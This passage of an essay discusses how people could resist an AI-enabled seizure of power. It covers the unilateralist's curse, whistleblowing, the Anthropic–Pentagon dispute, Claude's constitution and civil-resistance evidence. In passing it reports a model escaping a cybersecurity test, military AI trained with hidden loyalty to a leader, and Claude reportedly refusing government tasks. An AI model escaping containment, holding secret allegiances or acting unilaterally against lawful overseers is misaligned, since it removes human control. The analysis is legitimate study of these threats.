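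Renzo describes three substitutes for asking people now.

- People may have consented in the past. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus authorised Greece, Turkey and Britain to intervene if necessary to restore its constitutional settlement. Germany's constitutional right to resist could be read as past consent too.
- Outsiders may presume consent if they have good evidence that people have decided in favour but cannot say so.
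- If people could not decide at all, their consent may be hypothetical. The test is what they would agree to given the values they actually hold, and surveys can provide some evidence. Renzo mentions one that the Red Cross conducted in twelve war-torn countries.

The engineers cannot rely on presumed consent, because voters who have never heard of the danger have made no decision about it. Hypothetical consent is a more promising argument, but it also fails, even though most people presumably do not want a ruler they can never remove. Renzo relies on it when people are unable to consent, whereas the engineers could publish what they know and let people decide. If they choose not to ask for consent, they should not claim to have it. The public might also agree about the danger but reject the remedy. Many voters who would pay for guards at a data centre would be appalled if someone burned it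 down.

Publishing could also warn the leader and make her move sooner. If that is a risk, the engineers could take their evidence to a judge or a legislative committee that can meet in private. Approval from either would be weaker than majority consent, but far better than relying on the engineers' own opinion. If the leader controlled those bodies too, the engineers would have to guess what millions of strangers would want.

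A worldwide takeover would also affect people who have no vote in the leader's country. That country's citizens might welcome a project that promised to give them power over other countries. It would be strange if the people who stood to gain from domination could forbid its future victims to resist. This gives foreigners a reason to defend themselves, but not a right to choose the other country's government.

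### One false alarm is enough

Asking others also helps to catch mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what can go wrong when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges it independently. If the step is a bad idea, most of them will probably see that, but it happens anyway if just one of them thinks it is good. This can happen even if they are all unbiased and want what is best for everyone.

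If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten groups are watching the project leader, who is harmless, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of concluding that it must attack her. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With twenty groups, it is about 64 percent.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors write that Rotblat set off Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and his co-authors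 do not claim that he was wrong to speak. But he helped to create a dangerous technology because he feared that somebody else would get it first, and people who resist an AI project could make the same mistake.

Much of the risk disappears if a group needs others to agree before it acts. The table uses the same ten groups and 5 percent false alarm rate, and assumes that each group would recognise a real plot 60 percent of the time.

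| Groups that must agree | Chance of attacking a harmless leader | Chance of acting against a real plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 9% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 6 of 10 | Under 0.001% | 63% |

Requiring a second group to agree removes most of the false alarms and lets almost no additional real plots go ahead. Requiring a majority makes false alarms extremely rare but lets more than a third of real plots go ahead. These figures assume the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten groups had read the same forged document, they would probably all be wrong, and their agreement would be little better as evidence than one group's opinion.

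One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is difficult if they do not know who else is watching, and sharing the information may itself be the dangerous step. Conspirators also risk exposure with every message.

People can also correct for the curse individually. An engineer about to act can ask whether acting would still seem right if everyone else in her position had decided against it. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but if four people could act, each should require it to be one standard deviation above zero. Few people could do this calculation for a plot against an AI company, but most could be more cautious.

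The remaining remedy is to let somebody else decide, even if one still disagrees. That could mean obeying the law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar the following February. But an existing institution may be biased, and a vote may be held among the wrong people. A vote among everyone able to sabotage the project would leave out the public, including people who never acquired the means because they thought sabotage was wrong.

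One objection is that some of the best things people have done were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought nobody should. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether their principle would have improved history. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, and that the curse would have partly corrected for that.

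Perhaps both sides can accept Ellsberg's leak. He gave the public information and let them decide what to do about the war, whereas a saboteur leaves the public much less to decide. The unilateralist's curse still applies to leaks, especially of dangerous technical details, but other people can usually correct a mistaken warning.

The curse also works in reverse. If everyone must agree, one overly pessimistic member can block a good decision, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Institutions that authorise resistance therefore have to avoid both dangers.

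### Answering for force before and after

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes such an institution for war. A state that wanted to strike early would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to an impartial review after the attack. The reviewers would assess whether the state had told the truth about the threat and used proportionate force. States that had opposed the attack would also have to answer for what they had said, and either side could face sanctions depending on the findings.

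A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so one proposal is to have it deposit assets beforehand, as in the agreements that ended the American hostage crisis with Iran in 1981. A state that invaded without good reason would also lose much of its say over the occupation. If the Security Council blocked action, a state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

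Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of the coalition. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), they prefer to let a country choose in advance which states may intervene and in what circumstances, without the Council's approval. A fragile democracy could authorise its neighbours to stop a coup, including an AI-enabled one. This comes close to Renzo's idea of past consent. But the authorised states may have aims of their own. Turkey cited the 1960 treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and its troops are still there.

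*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects to the original proposal on moral grounds. One problem is that a fair procedure cannot make someone liable to attack if she has done nothing to become so; it can test the evidence against her, which at most makes a mistake less likely.

AI creates two further difficulties. If an attack destroys the project, reviewers may never learn whether the leader would have seized power, so they would have to judge narrower claims, such as whether the army's robots had a hidden loyalty to her. And if other states wrongly block action and the takeover succeeds, there may be nobody left who can punish them. The threat of punishment would therefore deter attacking too soon much more than waiting too long.

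### Could any existing body do this for AI?

The Security Council has the legal power to authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto action against their own AI projects. Buchanan and Keohane consider the Council legitimate despite serious flaws. It negotiates in secret, no court can review its decisions, and permanent members seldom face consequences for misusing the veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Council, but no agency has comparable powers over AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 to assess research on AI, but the panel cannot inspect laboratories and its mandate excludes military uses.

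Within a country, courts come much closer. A judge can demand documents, hear both sides and halt a project for a few weeks. American federal courts have a version of the deposit that Buchanan and Keohane wanted. A private party who asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before trial, normally has to put up money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful. But a judge needs a law to apply, so a legislature would have to require audits first. Judges would also need the expertise to understand the results. Courts would be less useful against a head of state who ignored them.

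States might be able to set up something informal sooner. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, propose that states explain their procedures before using drones and justify particular strikes afterwards, while an independent ombudsperson investigates and publicises abuses. A similar office for AI could hear allegations about secret loyalties or about sabotage by a rival. It could not stop anyone, and it would depend on states showing it secret evidence, but it would give frightened officials somewhere to take a claim before they acted on it.

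### When resisters keep the power they take

This checking matters partly because the engineers may be no safer than the leader. In "On Democratic Backsliding" (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo describes "promissory coups", in which plotters remove an elected government, say they are defending democracy and promise to hold elections soon. She found that these made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. Few led quickly to competitive elections, and even fewer led to a better democracy.

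Egypt fits her description. In 2013, after huge protests, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi removed the elected president and announced a plan for new elections. He won the presidency the next year with about 97 percent of the vote. Renzo reports that tens of thousands of people went to prison, many without charge or trial. He uses Sisi's government as his example of a regime that Egyptians could plausibly be permitted to overthrow.

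The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974 did keep their promise to hold elections within a year, holding them on the first anniversary of the coup. But the plotters in Bermeo's cases removed elected governments, and the engineers' country still has one, so a coup by the engineers would look more like Egypt's than Portugal's.

Even sincere resisters can bring a new ruler to power. According to *From Rebellion to Revolution*, planned revolutions often begin in a small secret cell, from which one person usually emerges as leader through ambition, skill or luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that would-be revolutionary leaders have to defeat rivals, recruit fighters and punish informers, usually without any chance to establish their right to do so. People who become good at these things may be reluctant to stop. Victory can also tempt them to overrule the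 public. Renzo (2018) criticises Buchanan for allowing force to override a newly liberated people's democratic choice of constitution if that is necessary to protect its future self-determination, a condition almost any victor could claim to meet.

AI would make a promise to step down harder to trust. Sisi needed soldiers and officials who could in principle have turned on him. Resisters who captured a machine army would not depend on such people, and neither would anyone who took it from them. Engineers who secretly trained the robots to obey their own committee, even if they meant to hand over control later, would have created the kind of concentrated power they set out to resist. Shutting the robots down would be better because it gives the engineers much less power than commanding them. If somebody has to control the robots for a time, the engineers could arrange beforehand for a court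 to do so, with human guards who answer to the legislature and a date on which the court's authority expires.

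## Refusal and disclosure by people inside companies and governments

Engineers who resign, or who show a judge the training data, gain no power they would later have to give back. They also harm few people, and if they are wrong, an investigation can clear the project leader. Refusal and disclosure work best early, when the project still needs its staff and almost nobody outside can see what is happening. For example, an engineer may see a test in which the army's robots obey the project leader over the government.

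Plotters also need insiders to keep quiet. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, explained why in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they back whoever they expect to win. A general planning a coup may therefore gather the senior officers and announce that everyone present has agreed. Officers who object say nothing because each thinks he is alone, and their silence convinces the rest. A single open refusal at that meeting could matter more than many resignations a month later. Engineers with private doubts may be in a similar position, although Singh studied soldiers, who have more to fear from picking the losing side.

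Technology workers have used their leverage before, with mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew its contract, but the programme carried on with other suppliers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had defeated one of the few bodies that could remove the company's leader, which shows that employees can use their power to protect a leader as well as to restrain one.

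Anyone thinking of resigning should also consider who would replace them. In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and he learns that if he declines, a much keener man will take it. Williams thought it too simple to conclude that George must accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Unlike George, the engineers can stay, refuse only the tasks that would give the leader unchecked power, and keep their access to the evidence. But people who stay can come to accept tasks they would once have refused, so it would help to decide beforehand which ones they will refuse.

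### When disclosure is permitted and when it is a duty

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. One of his examples was the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought employees may go public if three conditions hold:

- The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm.
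- They have told their immediate superior about it.
- If that achieved nothing, they have tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

Going public becomes a duty for insiders only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will lead to the necessary change. The chance of success must be worth the risk they take.

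The engineers would need something like the training data that makes the robots loyal to the boss, both to show serious harm and to have the kind of document De George had in mind. His conditions about internal channels suit a company whose managers may not realise how dangerous a product is. They fit the engineers' case badly, because if the danger is the boss's own plan, telling her only gives her time to hide it. The engineers should still look for somebody inside the company whom she doesn't control, such as an independent director, but they have no duty to warn her.

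In "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis objected that tests like De George's leave out some famous whistleblowers. For example, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, testified about the decision after the shuttle exploded, when he could no longer save the crew. Davis bases the duty to speak out on complicity instead. He argues that employees have this duty if they believe, correctly and with good reason, that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak out.

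On Davis's account, the engineer who trained the robots has a stronger duty to disclose than a cleaner who finds a memo about them. The account also suggests that resigning may not be enough, because the robots will stay loyal to the leader after the engineer leaves. But complicity can't be the only source of a duty to disclose. If the cleaner could prevent a takeover by sending the memo to a judge, it would be odd to say that she is free to throw it away because she had no part in the plot.

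Officials who leak state secrets face the further objection that they override an elected government's decisions about what to keep secret. Candice Delmas, in "The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing" (2015), calls such leaks a form of political vigilantism but thinks they can be justified if the leaker acts with suitable restraint and exposes something the public ought to know and debate. Rahul Sagar sets stricter conditions in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), including clear evidence of wrongdoing, no disproportionate danger to public safety and as narrow a disclosure as possible. An official who revealed the robots' hidden loyalty could meet these conditions, but would probably fail them by publishing the complete model to prove the point.

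Documents also matter because an outsider has to decide how much to believe. Suppose one leading project in ten is dangerous, and that somebody resigns in alarm from 60 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. After such a resignation, the chance that the project is dangerous is

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.09) = 40 percent.

Suppose that insiders produce convincing documents at 60 percent of dangerous projects and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 10 percent of all projects are dangerous, the chance that a project with such documents is dangerous is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.009), or about 87 percent. The inputs are invented, but the gap between this result and the one for a resignation explains why a resignation may be enough to justify an audit but not nearly enough to justify an attack.

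### What the law protects

An engineer who meets every philosopher's conditions for justified whistleblowing may still lose her job. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. One federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Private-sector laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws outside New York protect only people who report a breach of the law, and the engineer's project leader has not broken any law.

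In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government, because the danger was serious but not obviously illegal.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers some safety warnings, but only about catastrophic dangers, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also narrowed the group of people who qualify. The final version mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who found a secret loyalty by accident might not qualify, and a bloodless takeover might not count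 as a catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but this helps little when nobody has broken a rule.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap by protecting AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Accounts differ on whether the original bill covers contractors as well as employees. Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes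 before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Federal law could also weaken existing state protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a House proposal would override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. By December, one of the proposal's sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

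Even a good statute leaves employers with ways to discourage disclosure. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It can also be hard to prove why a company dismissed somebody. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for misconduct, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objection.

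Employees who do classified work risk prison as well as dismissal if they disclose it without authorisation. They can take secret evidence to an inspector general, and through that office to the intelligence committees of Congress. If they give it to a newspaper, they cannot defend themselves under the Espionage Act by arguing that the public needed to know. The project leader's classified government contracts may therefore do more than her engineers' employment contracts to keep them from speaking out.

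### Coxon's resignation

Resigning with a public warning avoids many of these legal problems because it need not reveal secrets. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced in a social media thread that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a related post that there was more than a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Neither man was mainly describing a takeover by people, but Kokotajlo made that connection the same day, writing that even if the companies managed to control such systems, they would obey "a tiny handful of people".

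The effect of Coxon's resignation is unclear. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence. Eight days after Coxon left, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a requirement that advanced AI systems have a kill switch, but Senator Rand Paul objected that it might burden everything from search engines to drug prescriptions, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Kennedy wanted the companies to hold the switch, which might help if an AI system escaped its developer's control but would not stop a project leader whose systems obeyed her.

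Employees who warn as a group are harder to dismiss than one who warns alone. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, let staff report risks anonymously to boards and regulators, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. They wanted a way to judge later warnings more than agreement with any particular one. This seems wise, since people who disagree about the size of the danger could still support these requests.

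### Anthropic and the Department of War

Companies can refuse too. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

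In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that if it kept refusing, the department could invoke the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential to national security, or designate it a "supply chain risk", as Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* recounts. Governments had previously reserved the "supply chain risk" label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic still refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal letters followed in March under two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

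On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the Defense Department's broader designation of Anthropic as a supply risk, calling it "illegal and baseless", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found that the government had been punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company had no backdoor into models running on national security systems. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

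On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute behind this designation covers manipulation by "any person", while the one in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary. The majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it said in public. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

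As a result, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. It was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

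Anthropic's supporters can describe its refusal as a check on state power. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are among the tools that would let a ruler do without informers, police and soldiers. A company that won't supply them is acting roughly like a soldier who won't fire on a crowd, and Anthropic refused openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the government calling them a national security threat. If she is right, other companies have a strong reason not to refuse.

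The government's supporters think a private company is overruling an elected government. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management, and the department argues that the law, rather than a vendor, should determine how the armed forces use a tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command." A supplier that can train the army's AI to refuse could also train it to have a hidden allegiance, and officials might be unable to tell the difference until an emergency. Good motives don't remove that danger, which may be why the majority read the statute as applying to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

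"Overruling" seems too strong a word while the department can buy from another company. Anthropic declined to help the government build autonomous weapons but did not stop it from building them. If Anthropic were the only company with capable models, the same refusal would amount to a veto over defence policy, and voters could reasonably object. The government had a fair reason to avoid a model that might refuse an order during an operation. That reason supports ending the contract, but not barring every contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

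Anthropic claims that its refusal lost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in. And no one can rely on a company to refuse when its own head is the person seeking power. Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind both the department and its suppliers, so that neither could claim the other was making the rules alone.

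### Machines that refuse

The dispute was partly about whether an AI system may refuse an order. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the September majority relied on occasions when Claude had supposedly declined tasks for government users, although Anthropic later resolved the problem.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. Like La Boétie, Anthropic reasons that usurpers depend on many helpers, so it wants Claude to regard itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is on a short list of things Claude must never do. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the person is using a fair process, is acting openly, and remains subject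 to courts, elections and a free press. In 2025 OpenAI said in its comparable document, the Model Spec, that it would not let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

A model can be forbidden to help with a coup without being required to prevent one. Anthropic wants Claude to decline and to object through legitimate channels, but not to deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or escape their control. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to more or less rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because the company does not trust Claude's judgement enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

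This caution seems justified. A model that mistakenly refuses a task delays it, and a human can do it instead, but a model that mistakenly locks a president out of his own army has carried out something like a coup. Someone could try to provoke this error by giving the model forged evidence that the lawful president was a usurper. Thousands of copies might then make the same error at once.

Refusal can nonetheless help a coup succeed if AI systems that refuse to join it also refuse orders to stop it. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need secret loyalties in only 10 percent of military AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The systems loyal to the plotter would take the important buildings unopposed, and the coup would look finished. Human commanders would therefore need the authority to order the remaining systems to defend the constitution,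 and those systems would have to obey.

The larger weakness is that the developer writes the rules, so they protect the public from its customers much better than from the developer itself. Anthropic can tell Claude to refuse Anthropic, but it could also train a later version without that instruction. Its constitution covers its general-access models and allows specialised ones to follow different rules. A government could demand such a version, and anyone who stole a model might be able to train the refusals out of it. The law may not require machines to refuse either. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to build military robots that simply obey the president.

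If the project leader decided to remove such a rule, she would still need somebody to change the training data, run the tests and approve the new model. Engineers do that work now, and they could refuse or tell a judge what she had asked them to do. Outside auditors might also notice the change, if she let them in. Once AI systems do the work, she would first need the system that trains the others to comply.

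## What protest and political violence have achieved

Once the leader of an AI project no longer needs her engineers, resistance has to come from outside the project. Citizens might march, strike, go to court or take up arms, and researchers know a good deal about how often these methods have worked against governments. But nearly all their evidence comes from struggles with rulers who needed human soldiers and workers, so it may overstate the chances of resisting a ruler who needed neither.

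### Mass campaigns since 1900

The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that involved at least 1,000 people and aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success only if its stated goal was met within a year of its peak and the campaign had clearly contributed to that result. By this standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

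Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often mainly because they are larger. The average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average violent one, because it is easier to stay home from work than to join a guerrilla army. A large crowd is also likely to include friends and relatives of the police, which gives officers a reason not to shoot that robots would not have. Chenoweth has told the story of a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to shoot at demonstrators in 2000 because he knew his children would be among them.

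Five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, a country also had a 57 percent chance of being a democracy, compared with less than 6 percent after a successful violent one. This difference should matter to anyone worried that resisters will keep the power they take.

Success has since become rarer. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but less than 34 percent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 percent. Part of the explanation is that nonviolent campaigns shrank, from an average peak of 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth also thinks movements rely too much on marches and too little on strikes, and that governments have learned to divide movements. Social media helps people gather a crowd quickly, but it also helps the police identify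 the people in it, and AI would presumably make identifying them easier still.

Critics have questioned how Chenoweth and Stephan classified the campaigns, because many "nonviolent" ones included riots or other unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing. Alexei Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) put campaigns with unarmed violence in a separate category and found that purely nonviolent campaigns no longer had an advantage over them. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley's *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) looked at 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with later political liberalisation. Neither result suggests that armed campaigns do better than unarmed ones, but both weaken the claim that a movement must stay entirely peaceful to win.

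The threshold of 1,000 participants also leaves out movements that the police crush early. If the police crush 30 of every 100 nonviolent movements, and 53 percent of the remaining 70 succeed, the true success rate is about 37 percent. Small armed groups disappear early as well, so it isn't clear which side this favours. People may also be more likely to take up arms against the governments least likely to give in, in which case violence would look less effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for differences between governments, but movements can't be assigned to violence at random, so some differences may remain.

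Perhaps the biggest limitation of this evidence for the engineers is that these campaigns mostly opposed governments that were already oppressing people. Hardly any tried to stop a company or an elected leader who might become oppressive later, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well preventive resistance works.

### Venezuela and Colombia

In *Resisting Backsliding* (2022), the political scientist Laura Gamboa compared how opponents responded to Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Álvaro Uribe in Colombia, two popular elected presidents who were trying to weaken the checks on their power.

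In April 2002, after a huge march towards the presidential palace in Caracas ended in gunfire, military officers forced Chávez from office. The businessman who replaced him dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court. Loyal troops and crowds restored Chávez within two days, and he then purged the army of officers he distrusted. That December, managers and workers at the state oil company joined a strike to make him resign. He outlasted the strike, which went on for about two months, and dismissed some 18,000 of the company's employees. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative elections, and his coalition won all 167 seats.

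Gamboa argues that by trying to remove Chávez so early and by irregular means, the opposition gave him grounds to crush it. Many people at home and abroad would have objected if he had purged the army without a reason, but after a coup he could say he was defending democracy. The opposition also lost the officers, oil managers and legislators who might have restrained him later. In August 2002 the Supreme Court was still independent enough to throw out charges against four officers accused of the coup, but two years later Chávez's allies enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters.

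Uribe's opponents relied on elections, courts and protests against particular measures. In 2003 they urged people to boycott a referendum that needed a 25 percent turnout, and all but one of his 15 proposals failed. They failed to stop him from changing the constitution to allow a second term, which he won in 2006. When his allies in Congress tried to call a referendum on a third term, opponents delayed the bill and recorded procedural irregularities. The Constitutional Court struck down the bill in February 2010, partly because of those irregularities, and Uribe left office that August.

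One objection is that the two countries differed in other ways. Chávez had oil money and a new constitution written largely by his supporters, while Colombia had an unusually strong constitutional court. Gamboa replies that Venezuela's opposition still had considerable resources when it risked them on a coup. She seems right that the coup made things worse, but we can't tell from two countries how much of the difference in outcomes was due to strategy.

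Her argument also adds to the timing model, which leaves out whether people can try again if early resistance fails. Suppose a coup has a 40 percent chance of stopping the leader, but failure ends all further resistance. Suppose also that a lawsuit has a 30 percent chance and that, if it fails, a strike still has a 20 percent chance. The lawful route then works with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44 percent, slightly better than the coup and with far less harm.

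If machines have made strikes useless, the lawful route has only its original 30 percent chance of success. Uribe's opponents had eight years, and they could recover from losing in 2006 because he did not become much harder to remove afterwards. The engineers have only until spring. This shorter deadline makes the case for early action stronger than it was in Caracas, but a failed coup would still be just as useful to the leader, especially if she is the head of state, because it would give her an excuse to dismiss the remaining officials who might disobey her.

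### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Koreans stopped their president from seizing power, even though they acted only after he had openly tried to. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether at least 151 members could reach the chamber and vote to end it.

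| Time | What happened | How hesitation helped |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television and accuses the opposition of anti-state activities. | It played no part yet. |
| About 10:50 p.m. | Police close the Assembly's gates. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreams his journey there, asks citizens to come and climbs the fence. | Police do not stop everyone who climbs over. |
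| 11:06 p.m. | Police begin letting members in. | They keep the gates open to members for about half an hour. |
| About 11:25 p.m. | The army announces a ban on all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police soon close the gates again. | Many members are already inside. |
| 11:48 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces at the Assembly. | A colonel had repeatedly refused to clear the flights because nobody would explain their purpose, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. |
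| About 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers break windows to enter the main building. Staff block corridors with furniture and spray fire extinguishers. | The soldiers push people but do not shoot. |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law. | Soldiers have not entered the chamber. |
| About 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law. | Soldiers had started leaving after the vote. |

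Commanders later described how close the vote came to failing. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag people out. He did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he received an order from a superior to remove members from the building, and that he told reinforcements to wait beyond a bridge over the Han River. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove the members. When the Constitutional Court dismissed him in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

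Some of the resistance did not depend on the soldiers' hesitation. Lee needed only a telephone to summon a crowd, and members had a clear constitutional procedure to follow when they arrived. But their margin was narrow, because with 190 members present, Yoon could have prevented a majority by keeping out another 40. Machines that closed every gate at 10:50 and guarded the whole fence could probably have done that without firing a shot. If other machines had cleared the helicopters to fly immediately, the soldiers would have arrived when far fewer members were in the building. The soldiers might also have behaved differently without a crowd and cameras around them, so it is hard to know how much their hesitation depended on the citizens' courage.

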